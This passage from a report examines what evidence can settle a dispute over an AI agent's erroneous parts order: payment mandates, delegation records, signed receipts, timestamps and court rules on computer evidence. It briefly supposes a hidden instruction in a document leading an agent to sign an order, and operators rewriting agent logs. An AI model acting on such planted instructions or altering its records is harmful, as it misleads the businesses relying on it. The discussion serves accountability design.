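The disputed order would fail two checks. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the quantity in the basket to match the mandate exactly, so the supplier would have to reject an order for 500 units, and 20,000 euros is over the payment limit. A checker must also refuse any mandate containing a type of limit it doesn't recognize. These checks don't depend on the agent behaving well, and AP2 explicitly treats every agent as a potential attacker.

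The signature on the open mandate may be weak evidence of what the employee approved, depending on who signs. In one version of the scheme, the employee approves the terms with a personal credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs after obtaining the employee's consent. If the employee and the company later disagree about the quantity, a mandate signed by the company is only the company's account of what the employee approved.

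The limits could also cause a dispute. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the value as 100.50. If a supplier and a payment company interpreted the unit differently, they would disagree about the limit by a factor of a hundred.

A more serious limitation for the running example is that version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. AP2 could record that the employee authorized the ordering agent, but not the planning agent's part in that authorization. The specification also leaves open how long the parties must keep the evidence and how an arbitrator would obtain it. It relies largely on the agent's own software to avoid using one open mandate for several purchases, though payment companies may refuse the duplicates.

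UCP, a protocol for the rest of the shopping process, specifies how AP2 mandates fit into a checkout. It requires the signed checkout mandate to include the supplier's signature, so neither side can later substitute other terms. According to *Provable Authority*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardizes the checkout. A supplier that knows which agent is at the checkout still needs to know what the employee allowed it to buy.

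The mechanisms leave different evidence behind:

| Mechanism | Who signs | What an arbitrator could check later | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Authorization server | The server's account of who acted for whom | Agents' signatures and detailed limits |
| Verified actor chain (draft) | Server and each agent | That each agent took part in its step | Limits on the task, and any proofs nobody kept |
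| Macaroon | Nobody; it uses a shared key | Nothing without the issuer's help | Who added each limit |
| Biscuit | Issuer, then temporary keys | That later limits only narrowed the first | Who added each limit |
| Verifiable credentials | Each delegating party | Every delegation and its terms | Shared rules on trust and revocation |
| South and colleagues | Login provider and user | That the user's key authorized this agent | The step to a second agent |
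| AP2 | User or agent provider, agent, merchant, payment processor | The limits, the basket and the response | Delegation between agents |

The parties can lose all of this evidence if they delete tokens after use. The supplier should keep the original tokens, the public keys it used to check them and the responses to its revocation checks. For AP2, the parties must store the mandates exactly as they received them, along with the hidden fields the agent revealed, because the receipts contain hashes of those bytes.

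### Provenance standards

Provenance records describe where something came from. The most general standard, W3C PROV, divides the world into things, activities and agents, and has a relation called "acted on behalf of". In simplified notation, a record of the disputed order would be:

```
wasGeneratedBy(order, purchase)
wasAssociatedWith(purchase, ordering-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(ordering-agent, planning-agent)
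actedOnBehalfOf(planning-agent, employee)
```

These last two lines describe the delegation path but omit the 10,000-euro limit and the 50 units. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore goes a little too far in treating them as equivalent to the delegation chain. PROV is a vocabulary and has no signatures of its own, so the purchasing service could write all four lines without the employee's knowledge. A PROV record is evidence of authority only if it points to signed mandates.

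In-toto, a framework for securing software production, has a project's owner sign a plan that lists the steps, such as testing and packaging, and the keys authorized to sign for each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with hashes of the files that went in and came out. The plan is effectively a mandate for making software. More general in-toto attestations are signed statements about any file, identified by its hash. They could show that an AI agent's program came from approved source code, but they would not cover what the program did once it was running.

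C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed manifest to images, video and other media files. The manifest contains a hash of the content and statements about how it was made or edited, and the provider of the camera or software usually signs it. If the supplier's quote were a PDF, C2PA could link it to the software that produced it. The signature wouldn't show that the price was right or that anybody had authority to accept the quote. Anyone can also remove the manifest from a copy of the file.

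### Where the evidence breaks

Shared credentials can make a delegation chain unreliable from the first step. If the planning agent can use the employee's signing key, the agent may have issued the mandate for 10,000 euros itself. API keys, the fixed passwords that programs often use, create the same problem because a service accepts anyone who has one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

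Mandates can also be too broad to show whether the employee wanted a particular purchase. Suppose the planning agent had passed on the employee's terms, "parts, up to 10,000 euros", and the parts cost 15 euros each. An order for 500 units would come to 7,500 euros and pass every check. The record would prove that the agents had authority for a purchase that nobody wanted. Tighter mandates help only if someone knows the right quantity in advance. Asking the employee to approve each order is safer, but South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people faced with too many requests approve them without reading.

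Links in the chain of delegation often go missing where one company's system meets another's. The supplier may trust the purchasing service's platform and receive a valid token from it, but never learn that the employee exists. The companies may also describe permissions differently, so the supplier's software can't determine whether "maintenance supplies" covers this part. The buyer may prefer not to show the whole chain, since a supplier that sees a 10,000-euro limit knows how much it might charge. AP2's separate mandates help keep that limit private, because the supplier can check the quantity while the payment companies check the budget.

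Suppose the firm revokes both mandates at 10:05, and a correct order for 50 units reaches the supplier at 10:06. If the supplier last downloaded the list of revoked mandates at 10:00, it will accept the order. A year later, an arbitrator who finds a revoked mandate and an accepted order in the record will need to know when the firm published the revocation and when the supplier last checked the list. The firm might back-date its notice, and the supplier might falsely claim to have checked at 10:04. Keeping the revocation list in a log with independent witnesses would establish when the firm published the revocation, and signed and dated status replies would establish when the supplier last checked.

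Short-lived mandates reduce the problem. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last an hour. But even a short-lived mandate can remain valid after the task is done. Once the ordering agent has bought 50 units, a mandate valid until noon would let it buy another 50, unless the mandate works only once or the firm revokes it immediately.

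An agent may also have authority from more than one source. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that can revoke a single link while a shared agent keeps working through any independent link that is still valid. If the firm's maintenance department had also authorized the ordering agent, revoking the planning agent's mandate wouldn't stop it from buying parts. Each order would have to include the mandate it relied on, or the purchasing service could choose the more convenient one after a dispute began.

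## Signatures and receipts that cannot later be denied

A mandate shows what the ordering agent was allowed to buy. The supplier also needs evidence that the order came from the purchasing service, and the service needs evidence that the supplier received it. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), the international standard for such evidence, concentrates on four kinds (origin, submission, transport and delivery) and mentions receipt as an additional one. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, quote definitions from an earlier ISO draft, which would apply to the disputed order like this:

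| Evidence of | Who signs it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Purchasing service | The service approved the order's content and sent it |
| Submission | Delivery authority | The authority accepted the order for sending |
| Transport | Delivery authority | The authority gave the order to the supplier |
| Receipt | Supplier | The supplier received the order |
| Delivery | Supplier | The supplier received the order and recognized its content |

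A delivery authority is an independent service that carries messages. Its evidence matters most when the recipient may want to deny receiving one. If the planning agent had sent its correction ("50, not 500") through such an authority, a transport token could show that the correction reached the purchasing service at 10:04. By contrast, an acknowledgment like PeerReview's needs the recipient's signature.

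None of this evidence shows that the supplier agreed to sell. Its acceptance is a separate message, which needs its own evidence of origin.

### Why two companies can't simply swap signatures

Suppose the purchasing service and the supplier have settled on 500 units at 40 euros and only need to exchange a signed order for a signed acceptance. If the service signs first, the supplier can wait to see whether the market price changes. It can sell the parts to somebody else if the price rises, or sign the acceptance and insist on 40 euros if it falls. Meanwhile, the service can't prove that the supplier agreed to anything. If the supplier signs first, the service can wait in the same way.

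Sending the signatures in pieces doesn't solve this. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner summarize a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi. Assume that a protocol with no third party always ends fairly. At some point, a message from the supplier must give the service enough for a usable signature. The supplier doesn't trust the service, so it sends that message only if it already has a usable signature from the service. But then the supplier can stop just before sending the message and leave the service with nothing, so the protocol isn't fair.

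Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) similarly proved that fair exchange is impossible in networks with predictable timing unless there is an identified party that everyone trusts from the start. Protocols that release the signatures bit by bit can make the unfairness small, but they need many messages, and Zhou, Deng and Bao (2000), in *Some Remarks on a Fair Exchange Protocol*, consider them too cumbersome to use.

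These results concern strong fairness, where both sides get what they expected or neither gets anything useful. Under weak fairness, an honest party may lose out but can prove to a court that it followed the protocol. That proof may be enough for two companies with a contract and a court they both recognize. It is less useful to an agent buying from an unfamiliar supplier abroad, and Pagnia and colleagues warn that most countries have not settled what such a proof must contain.

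### The Zhou–Gollmann protocol

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, use a trusted third party but give it little to do. Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, describe the steps, which would work like this for the order:

1. The service encrypts the order with a key K to get the ciphertext C. It sends C to the supplier with a random label L, and signs the supplier's name, L and C.
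2. The supplier can't read the order yet. It signs the service's name, L and C, and returns the signature.
3. The service sends K to the third party, with a signature over the supplier's name, L and K.
4. The third party signs a confirmation that names both companies, L and K, and puts it in a public directory.
5. Both companies download the confirmation, and the supplier uses K to decrypt the order.

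The supplier needs the service's signature from step 1 and the third party's confirmation to prove that the service sent the order. The service needs the supplier's signature from step 2 and the same confirmation to prove that the supplier could read it. If the service stops before step 3, the supplier has a file it cannot read and the service has only a receipt for that file. Once the third party publishes the confirmation, both can complete their evidence. An arbitrator can decide from these items without a log of the network traffic.

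Bella and Paulson checked this reasoning with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in a model with any number of parties and overlapping sessions. They proved, for example, that the supplier can hold the confirmation only if the service lodged the key. They also noted that the service's evidence is a little weaker than the supplier's, because it shows that the supplier could download K but not that it did. Zhou and Gollmann answer that the recipient will want the confirmation to use in a dispute.

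That is true of an order the supplier hopes to enforce, but not of the planning agent's correction, which the purchasing service may have reason to deny receiving. The protocol still helps because the service has to sign for the correction before it can read it, so it can't reject only unfavorable messages. But it can refuse to sign for any messages at all. The firm would then need a delivery authority, whose evidence doesn't depend on the recipient's cooperation.

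### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

In the 1996 protocol, every exchange goes through the third party. *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) presents a variant that involves the third party only if someone can't obtain the expected evidence. Protocols of this type are called optimistic. Early ones relied on time limits, so an honest party could wait hours for a long limit to expire or fail to get help in time under a short one. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner) describes a protocol in which either side can force a fair ending at any time by contacting the third party.

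Zhou, Deng and Bao's protocol for exchanging a message and a receipt has four steps when all goes well:

1. The service sends the encrypted order and its signature, along with a copy of K that only the third party can decrypt.
2. The supplier returns a signed receipt for the encrypted order.
3. The service sends K, with a signature.
4. The supplier returns a signed receipt for K.

If the supplier never answers the first message, the service asks the third party to cancel the exchange. If the supplier has signed for the encrypted order but never gets K, it sends the messages to the third party, which decrypts K and signs a confirmation. If the service never gets the last receipt, it can ask for the same confirmation and use that instead. The third party must never both cancel and confirm the same exchange. It handles only the key, so it doesn't see the order.

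They designed this version after finding a flaw in a related protocol by Asokan and colleagues. In that protocol, the supplier could take the first message straight to the third party and obtain the order without replying to the service. When the service tried to cancel, the third party would tell it to request a substitute receipt, but that request had to include the supplier's missing reply. This left the service with no evidence that the supplier had the order. In the repaired version, the third party gives the service the supplier's receipt when it refuses to cancel.

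For a direct swap of the order and the acceptance, the signature protocol of Asokan and colleagues fits better. It encrypts each signature so that only the third party can open it, and includes a proof that the encrypted signature is valid. If one company stops halfway, the other can get the real signature from the third party. The method works with common signature schemes as they are, so the companies wouldn't have to change their order format.

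Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues prove in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a party that holds off from calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. For example, while a buying service waits for a reply, a supplier that knows the terms can look for a better buyer before deciding whether to go ahead. Software agents could reduce this advantage by contacting the third party after a few seconds, though that would give the third party more work.

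### A formal definition for agents

These protocols cover messages between companies. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) defines non-repudiation for everything an agent does. The paper is mainly about scientific fraud, but one section extends its argument to agents.

The definition starts with a rule D that selects the actions to account for, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. For every action x_k that D selects, the record must contain an entry that binds together:

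- the identity α_k of the agent that performed the action;
- its content (ι_k, ω_k), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- its position in the order of the session.

The record must prevent anyone, including the agent and its operator, from denying or changing an entry after the session without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. When several agents work at once, the record only has to preserve a partial order. The record must also be complete, meaning that no selected action takes effect before its entry is in the record. Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this condition.

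This condition is hard to reconcile with the definition of content, because an entry made before the order goes out can't contain the supplier's reply. A recorder would need a second entry for the output.

Keita and Homan's own system, K-Veritas, opens each session with a statement of D signed by an outside server. A hook in the agent's software then adds each selected action to a hash chain, and the server signs the last hash when the session closes. In the design as described, the server doesn't sign the links in between, so a purchasing service that could alter the recording software could rewrite the order before the session closed, and the server would sign the false version. Keita and Homan accept that software alone can't protect the records from someone who controls the operating system, and they plan to add hardware protection. In a dispute between companies, however, the operator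 usually has that control. Anyone who stole the server's key could also produce valid records of any action.

The choice of D matters just as much. If D selected outgoing messages but not incoming ones, the record would contain the order for 500 units but not the correction. The definition also doesn't require evidence that the supplier received the order, or that anyone had authority to place it.

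### Who used the key

McCullagh and Caelli argue that cryptographers and lawyers mean different things by non-repudiation. They quote one technical definition, an authentication that nobody can later refute. In law, an alleged signer can always contest a signature, either as a forgery or as a genuine signature obtained through fraud or undue influence. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) attributes the stronger sense of the term to some engineers and to the marketing staff of companies that sell electronic signatures.

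A valid digital signature shows that someone used a key, but not who. On paper, an independent witness can watch a person sign, but a certificate authority only vouches for the owner of a key and isn't present when anyone uses it. McCullagh and Caelli describe how a malicious program could copy a key from a computer and then delete itself. In that case, neither side could prove its account, whichever of them the law required to do so. (Courts' presumptions about such evidence are a separate matter.)

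If the supplier produces an order for 500 units with a valid signature, what the purchasing service can plausibly say depends on where the key was:

| Who holds the key | What the service might say | Evidence that could test this |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Someone copied the key, or a hidden instruction in a document led the agent to sign | Records of access to the key and of everything the agent read |
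| The company hosting the agent | The host's staff or another program used the key | The host's record of each request for a signature |
| The agent's vendor | The vendor signed without being asked | A request to the vendor, signed with the service's own key |

The claim about a hidden instruction differs from the others because it concerns responsibility rather than forgery. Anyone who makes it concedes that the service's agent signed the order.

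In Sahu's receipt format, the policy software holds the signing key. The receipt can name an agent and a user, but unless an outside identity system confirms those names, the only evidence for them is that the software put them in the receipt, so a receipt with a valid signature could still name the wrong agent.

Keita and Homan go further by requiring an independent service to hold the key, so that the party making a claim can't forge the record behind it. This makes records harder to fabricate, but it also makes it easier for the purchasing service to deny an order, because the signature is no longer its own. The supplier would do best to ask for both an order signed with the purchasing service's key and a record signed by an independent party.

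McCullagh and Caelli's remedy is a signing system that outside experts have examined to confirm that nobody can use the key without permission. For an agent, this could be a separate device that checks each order against the mandate before signing it. The device would not have signed the order for 500 units, and the service would have had trouble blaming a valid signature on a thief.

### Stolen keys and false dates

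Suppose the service reports at noon that somebody has stolen its key and revokes the certificate. The thief can still sign a new order and date it 10:06. An arbitrator who sees only a valid signature and a written date can't tell this forgery from the real order. A dishonest service could exploit this by falsely reporting a theft to escape an order it regretted.

A trusted timestamp helps if it covers the signature as well as the text. If an outside authority stamped the signed order at 10:07, nobody can have forged it with a key stolen at noon. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC standard therefore requires either the signer or the verifier to use a timestamping or time-marking service. A timestamping service certifies that data existed before a given time, while a time-marking service records that it received the data's hash by then. The standard recommends these services for keeping evidence valid after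 a certificate expires or is revoked.

The timestamp gives only the latest possible time for the signature. If the order also contains a hash of the supplier's signed quote, the service must have signed the order after the supplier issued the quote. Together, the timestamp and the hash might narrow the time of signing to a few minutes. They don't help if the service claims that the theft happened at nine o'clock and that it didn't notice until noon. The arbitrator would then need evidence about the theft itself.

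### Renewing old evidence

Even a key that nobody steals becomes less secure with time. An RSA public key, one of the most common kinds, contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key and sign anything with it. In 2020, researchers announced that they had factored an 829-bit RSA number, and NIST no longer approves 1024-bit keys for new signatures.

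K-Veritas signs with 4096-bit keys, which are much harder to break. But a supplier whose old orders were signed with 1024-bit keys has evidence that a well-equipped opponent might now be able to forge. Switching to a longer key doesn't protect these orders unless the purchasing service agrees to sign them again.

The supplier can renew the timestamp without the service's help while the old signature is still secure. As when renewing hash functions, the new timestamp should cover everything the supplier would need to show: the order, the signature, the certificate, the result of the revocation check and the previous timestamp. If someone breaks the service's key in 2035, a timestamp from 2030 still shows that the signature existed when nobody could forge it. The timestamping authority's signature also weakens over time, so the supplier has to repeat the process before that signature is no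 longer secure.

Waiting for news that an algorithm has failed would be risky, because whoever finds a weakness may at first keep it private to give people time to replace vulnerable systems, and someone storing old contracts may not know which signatures are affected. Renewing signatures on a fixed schedule, and switching algorithms when the current one starts to look doubtful, avoids depending on that knowledge.

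Signing twice from the start adds some protection. Sahu's format allows a second signature over the same bytes with a different algorithm, so a forger would have to break both algorithms if the verifier requires both signatures. Each company should also renew the evidence it expects to rely on, because the supplier can't count on the purchasing service to preserve a 20,000-euro order that the service would prefer to deny.

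## Machine-generated records in court and legal duties to keep them

If the supplier sues for its 20,000 euros, it will need a court to accept a computer file as evidence of the order. Courts generally have four questions about such a file:

| Question | In the disputed purchase | What a signed, tamper-evident log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? | Did the file come from the purchasing service's recorder? | A signature and an unbroken hash chain |
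| Is it hearsay? | Does the file repeat what a person said outside court, as proof that it was true? | Nothing |
| Was the machine reliable? | Does the recorder write down the quantity that the agent really sent? | Little, unless someone has tested the recorder |
| How much weight does it deserve? | Should the judge believe this log or the firm's? | Evidence that nobody has changed it since a certain date |

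A US judge can exclude a file because of problems with authenticity, hearsay or reliability. Arbitrators usually have more freedom to admit evidence, so the same problems mostly affect how much weight they give the file.

### Authentication in US federal courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets a low standard for authenticity. The supplier needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the file is what the supplier says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the supplier can provide this by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". An engineer could explain how the recorder captures each message and report tests in which the recorded quantities matched the real ones.

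Since December 2017, a written certificate has often been enough to authenticate electronic records under the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a record that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. According to the notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the certifier will normally check that the original and the copy have the same hash.

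This use of hashes is narrower than their use in a tamper-evident log. The hashes will match even if the purchasing service changed 500 to 50 the day before an examiner copied the file, so the supplier still needs an earlier commitment held by an outsider.

A certificate under either rule establishes only authenticity. The notes give the example of a defendant who accepts that data came from a hard drive but denies having put it there. Similarly, the purchasing service could accept that the log is genuine and still argue that its recorder misread the order. The other side must receive notice of the certificate early enough to hire a technical expert if it needs one.

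No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to have depended on an AI agent's log. The closest cases involve ordinary computer records. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under that rule. The courts admitted the evidence, or were prepared to, in 12 of them. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in only two. The most common alternative was testimony from someone who knew the system.

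Several courts in these cases wanted more than proof of origin. One refused to treat data about a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. Another declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale because the government's certificate didn't establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A company that expects to use an agent's log in court should therefore keep test results for its recorder as well as the hashes.

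### When a log is hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. The main objection is that nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, concludes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to the output of an AI system, because cross-examination couldn't solve the problem.

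"Hearsay" is therefore an analogy when Dai and colleagues use it for a record backed only by an agent's own software. A US court might not treat such a record as hearsay, though a judge could still find it unreliable.

An agent's log can also contain human statements. If an engineer at the purchasing service had added the note "customer confirmed 500 by phone", the service would need an exception to the hearsay rule to use the note as proof of the call. The usual exception covers records that a business makes routinely, unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. The supplier could more easily use the service's log, because US rules generally let a party use an opponent's own statements against that opponent.

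### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 requires expert testimony in federal courts to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that have been reliably applied. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert. To close this gap, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in August 2025 published a draft Rule 707 that would have applied the same standards to "machine-generated evidence".

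Most commenters thought that term was too broad. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that it would literally cover any computer printout. In May 2026, the committee changed the wording to "artificial intelligence" and added an advance notice requirement. Furman explains that the revised draft would normally require an expert to show how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

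The committee did not send this version out for comment. The committee above it also decided in June not to act for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rule is adopted, it can't take effect before December 2029. Utah already has its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which took effect on March 6, 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

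The federal draft probably wouldn't cover the log entry for the disputed order, because "sent: 500 units" is a plain fact, not an expert's opinion. It could cover an AI system's conclusion, based on the three companies' logs, that the ordering agent had added the extra zero. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records such a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An analysis that an auditor could replay would have a better chance of reaching the jury.

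The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve. A party that called a record an AI forgery would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was one. The other side would then have to show that the record was more likely than not authentic. If the purchasing service made a credible claim that the supplier had fabricated the order, the service's own signature on the order would be strong evidence against that claim. A timestamp from the day of the purchase wouldn't disprove it.

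### The Post Office Horizon convictions

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, entered their sales and payments into it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded that the subpostmaster repay it and prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. In May 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of them at once through a special act.

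Many of the shortfalls had never existed. In a civil judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that software faults had repeatedly created false shortfalls. In 2015, the screen at a Scottish branch appeared to freeze while someone was recording a transfer of 8,000 pounds. Further key presses recorded the transfer four times, which left a false discrepancy of 24,000 pounds. A hash chain over those entries would still have verified, because the system itself had made each one.

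Fujitsu's archive sealed files with checksums, and staff looked for gaps in the message numbers when they extracted data for a trial. These checks could show that the archived data hadn't changed since the system stored it, but not that the cash was missing or that the subpostmaster had made every entry.

It became important to know who had made an entry because Fujitsu's staff could insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied this for years. In the version of Horizon used until 2010, an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. Separate logs of staff with special access might have exposed such changes, but until July 2015 those logs recorded only when staff signed in and out, not what they did.

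If each branch had signed its transactions with a key that only the subpostmaster could use, any transaction that Fujitsu inserted would have lacked a valid signature. A key stored in the branch's computer would have helped less, because staff with remote control of that computer could have used the key too.

The most useful records were often outside the transaction log. Fujitsu kept a database of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing in the civil litigation. An arbitrator in the purchasing dispute would likewise want the service's bug reports, other customers' complaints about wrong quantities, and records of engineers' access to the agent.

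### The English presumption that computers work

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, courts in England and Wales currently presume that a computer was working correctly and that evidence generated by its software is accurate, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that a shortfall in Horizon's records could therefore count as proof of a real shortfall unless the defendant showed that something was wrong with the system.

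Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded statements produced by a computer from criminal trials unless the party using them showed that the computer had been operating properly. After Parliament repealed that section, courts went back to the older common-law (judge-made) presumption that the computer had been operating properly.

A party can rebut the presumption. According to the EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, evidence that the software may have malfunctioned is enough to shift the burden to whoever relies on its output. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that people without access to the system can rarely get this evidence. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, faced this problem in a civil case that the Post Office won in 2007. He had no lawyer at the trial. The judge found that Horizon was working properly and ordered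 him to pay about £26,000. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 then bankrupted him.

DIGIT reports that the government has attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. A different presumption wouldn't have stopped a party from misleading the court, but the existing one meant that the Post Office could win without first proving that Horizon was reliable. If the Post Office had needed to prove this, judges would have had a reason to ask for the error records in every contested case.

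The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025. It was concerned that stricter rules could slow ordinary prosecutions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* (2025). It therefore wanted any change to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. An agent's log would be hard to place because it involves both. The ordering agent generated the words "500 units", and its recorder copied them into the log. If the rule were applied only to the recorder, it could miss the agent's output, which is the part most likely to be wrong.

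In February and March 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the March amendment would have abolished the presumption and made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Its sponsor withdrew it on March 10, leaving the presumption in place. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported the amendment, had come away from earlier meetings with the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

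Changing procedural rules may not be enough. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes them, agreed in June that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because common law governs that. The presumption about computers also comes from common law, so the committee might be able to require more disclosure and testing but not abolish the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot also asked for changes to the rules for civil cases. Without those changes, reforming criminal procedure wouldn't affect the dispute over the 500 units.

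Other countries already require more. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot summarized a letter in which the minister said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. In Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication.

### European presumptions for signatures and ledgers

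The European Union's eIDAS regulation, amended in 2024, favors certain kinds of electronic evidence. The strongest effects are for "qualified" tools, which depend on a provider that a national authority supervises:

| Qualified tool | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Equivalent to a handwritten signature |
| Electronic seal | Presumption that the data is intact and its stated origin correct |
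| Timestamp | Presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data intact |
| Registered delivery service | Presumption that the data is intact, that the identified sender sent it and the identified recipient received it, and that the times are accurate |
| Electronic ledger | Presumption that the records are intact and in a unique and accurate chronological order |

Under eIDAS, only a human can make an electronic signature, and a company uses a seal instead. The purchasing service would therefore seal its agent's orders. If it used a qualified seal, a court would presume that the order for 500 units came from the service and hadn't changed since it was sealed. The service could still try to prove otherwise, for example by showing that somebody had stolen its key.

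The registered delivery service would be the most useful tool for the planning agent's correction. A qualified one would give the firm a presumption that the purchasing service received "50, not 500" at 10:04. The purchasing service would then have to show that it didn't, instead of the firm having to prove receipt.

The 2024 amendment added the rules on ledgers. A qualified ledger must establish the origin of its records, put them in a unique chronological order, and make any later change immediately detectable. One or more qualified trust service providers must create and manage it. A hash chain run by the purchasing service wouldn't qualify, and neither would an ordinary public blockchain, however hard it is to alter. Courts can't reject either merely for being electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on the record must persuade the court without the presumption.

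The presumption about order covers only the sequence of records in the ledger. As in a SCITT log, this sequence may differ from the order in which the agents sent their messages. None of these presumptions covers whether an entry is true.

### Whose act an automated order is

A court that accepts the log still has to decide whose order it records. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, but it has no force in a country that hasn't enacted it. Parties could still write similar terms into a contract.

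The model law confirms that a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed the automated steps that formed it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't escape attribution just because the result was unexpected.

Under an accompanying provision, the other party can't rely on a system's action if the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known this. If the supplier had sold the firm 50 units a month for three years, the supplier's own sales records might show that it should have questioned an order for 500. If this was the firm's first order, the supplier would have had much less reason for doubt.

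Attribution depends on evidence about who was using the ordering agent. The purchasing service ran it for the firm's benefit, and who counts as the user may depend on the contract between them as well as on agency law. A log that names "ordering-agent" wouldn't help the court much unless it also identifies the operator, the customer and the mandate.

### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains three main duties concerning logs, all limited to high-risk AI systems:

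- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep those logs if they are under its control.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system, for logs under their control.

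Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Data-protection law may limit what they can keep. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

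None of the three articles requires tamper evidence, so a provider could store its logs in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or performance, but it doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or outside commitments, and it isn't aimed at an operator that rewrites its own records. Article 73 comes a little closer to preserving evidence. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

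The AI Act leaves the details to technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. If a provider follows a harmonized standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the Act's requirements that the standard covers. Unlike the eIDAS presumptions, this one doesn't make a log's contents more credible in a contract dispute.

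The duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, and older compliance guides still give that date. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterward.

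An agent that buys factory parts isn't on the Annex III list, so the act probably wouldn't require any of the three companies to log the disputed order. Even where the act applies, six months may be too short, since English law, for example, normally gives a party six years to sue for breach of contract. The firm would do better to put its own requirements into its contract with the purchasing service: which actions to log, how long to keep the records, who receives the commitments, and who may inspect the log after a dispute begins.

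## Privacy and confidentiality costs

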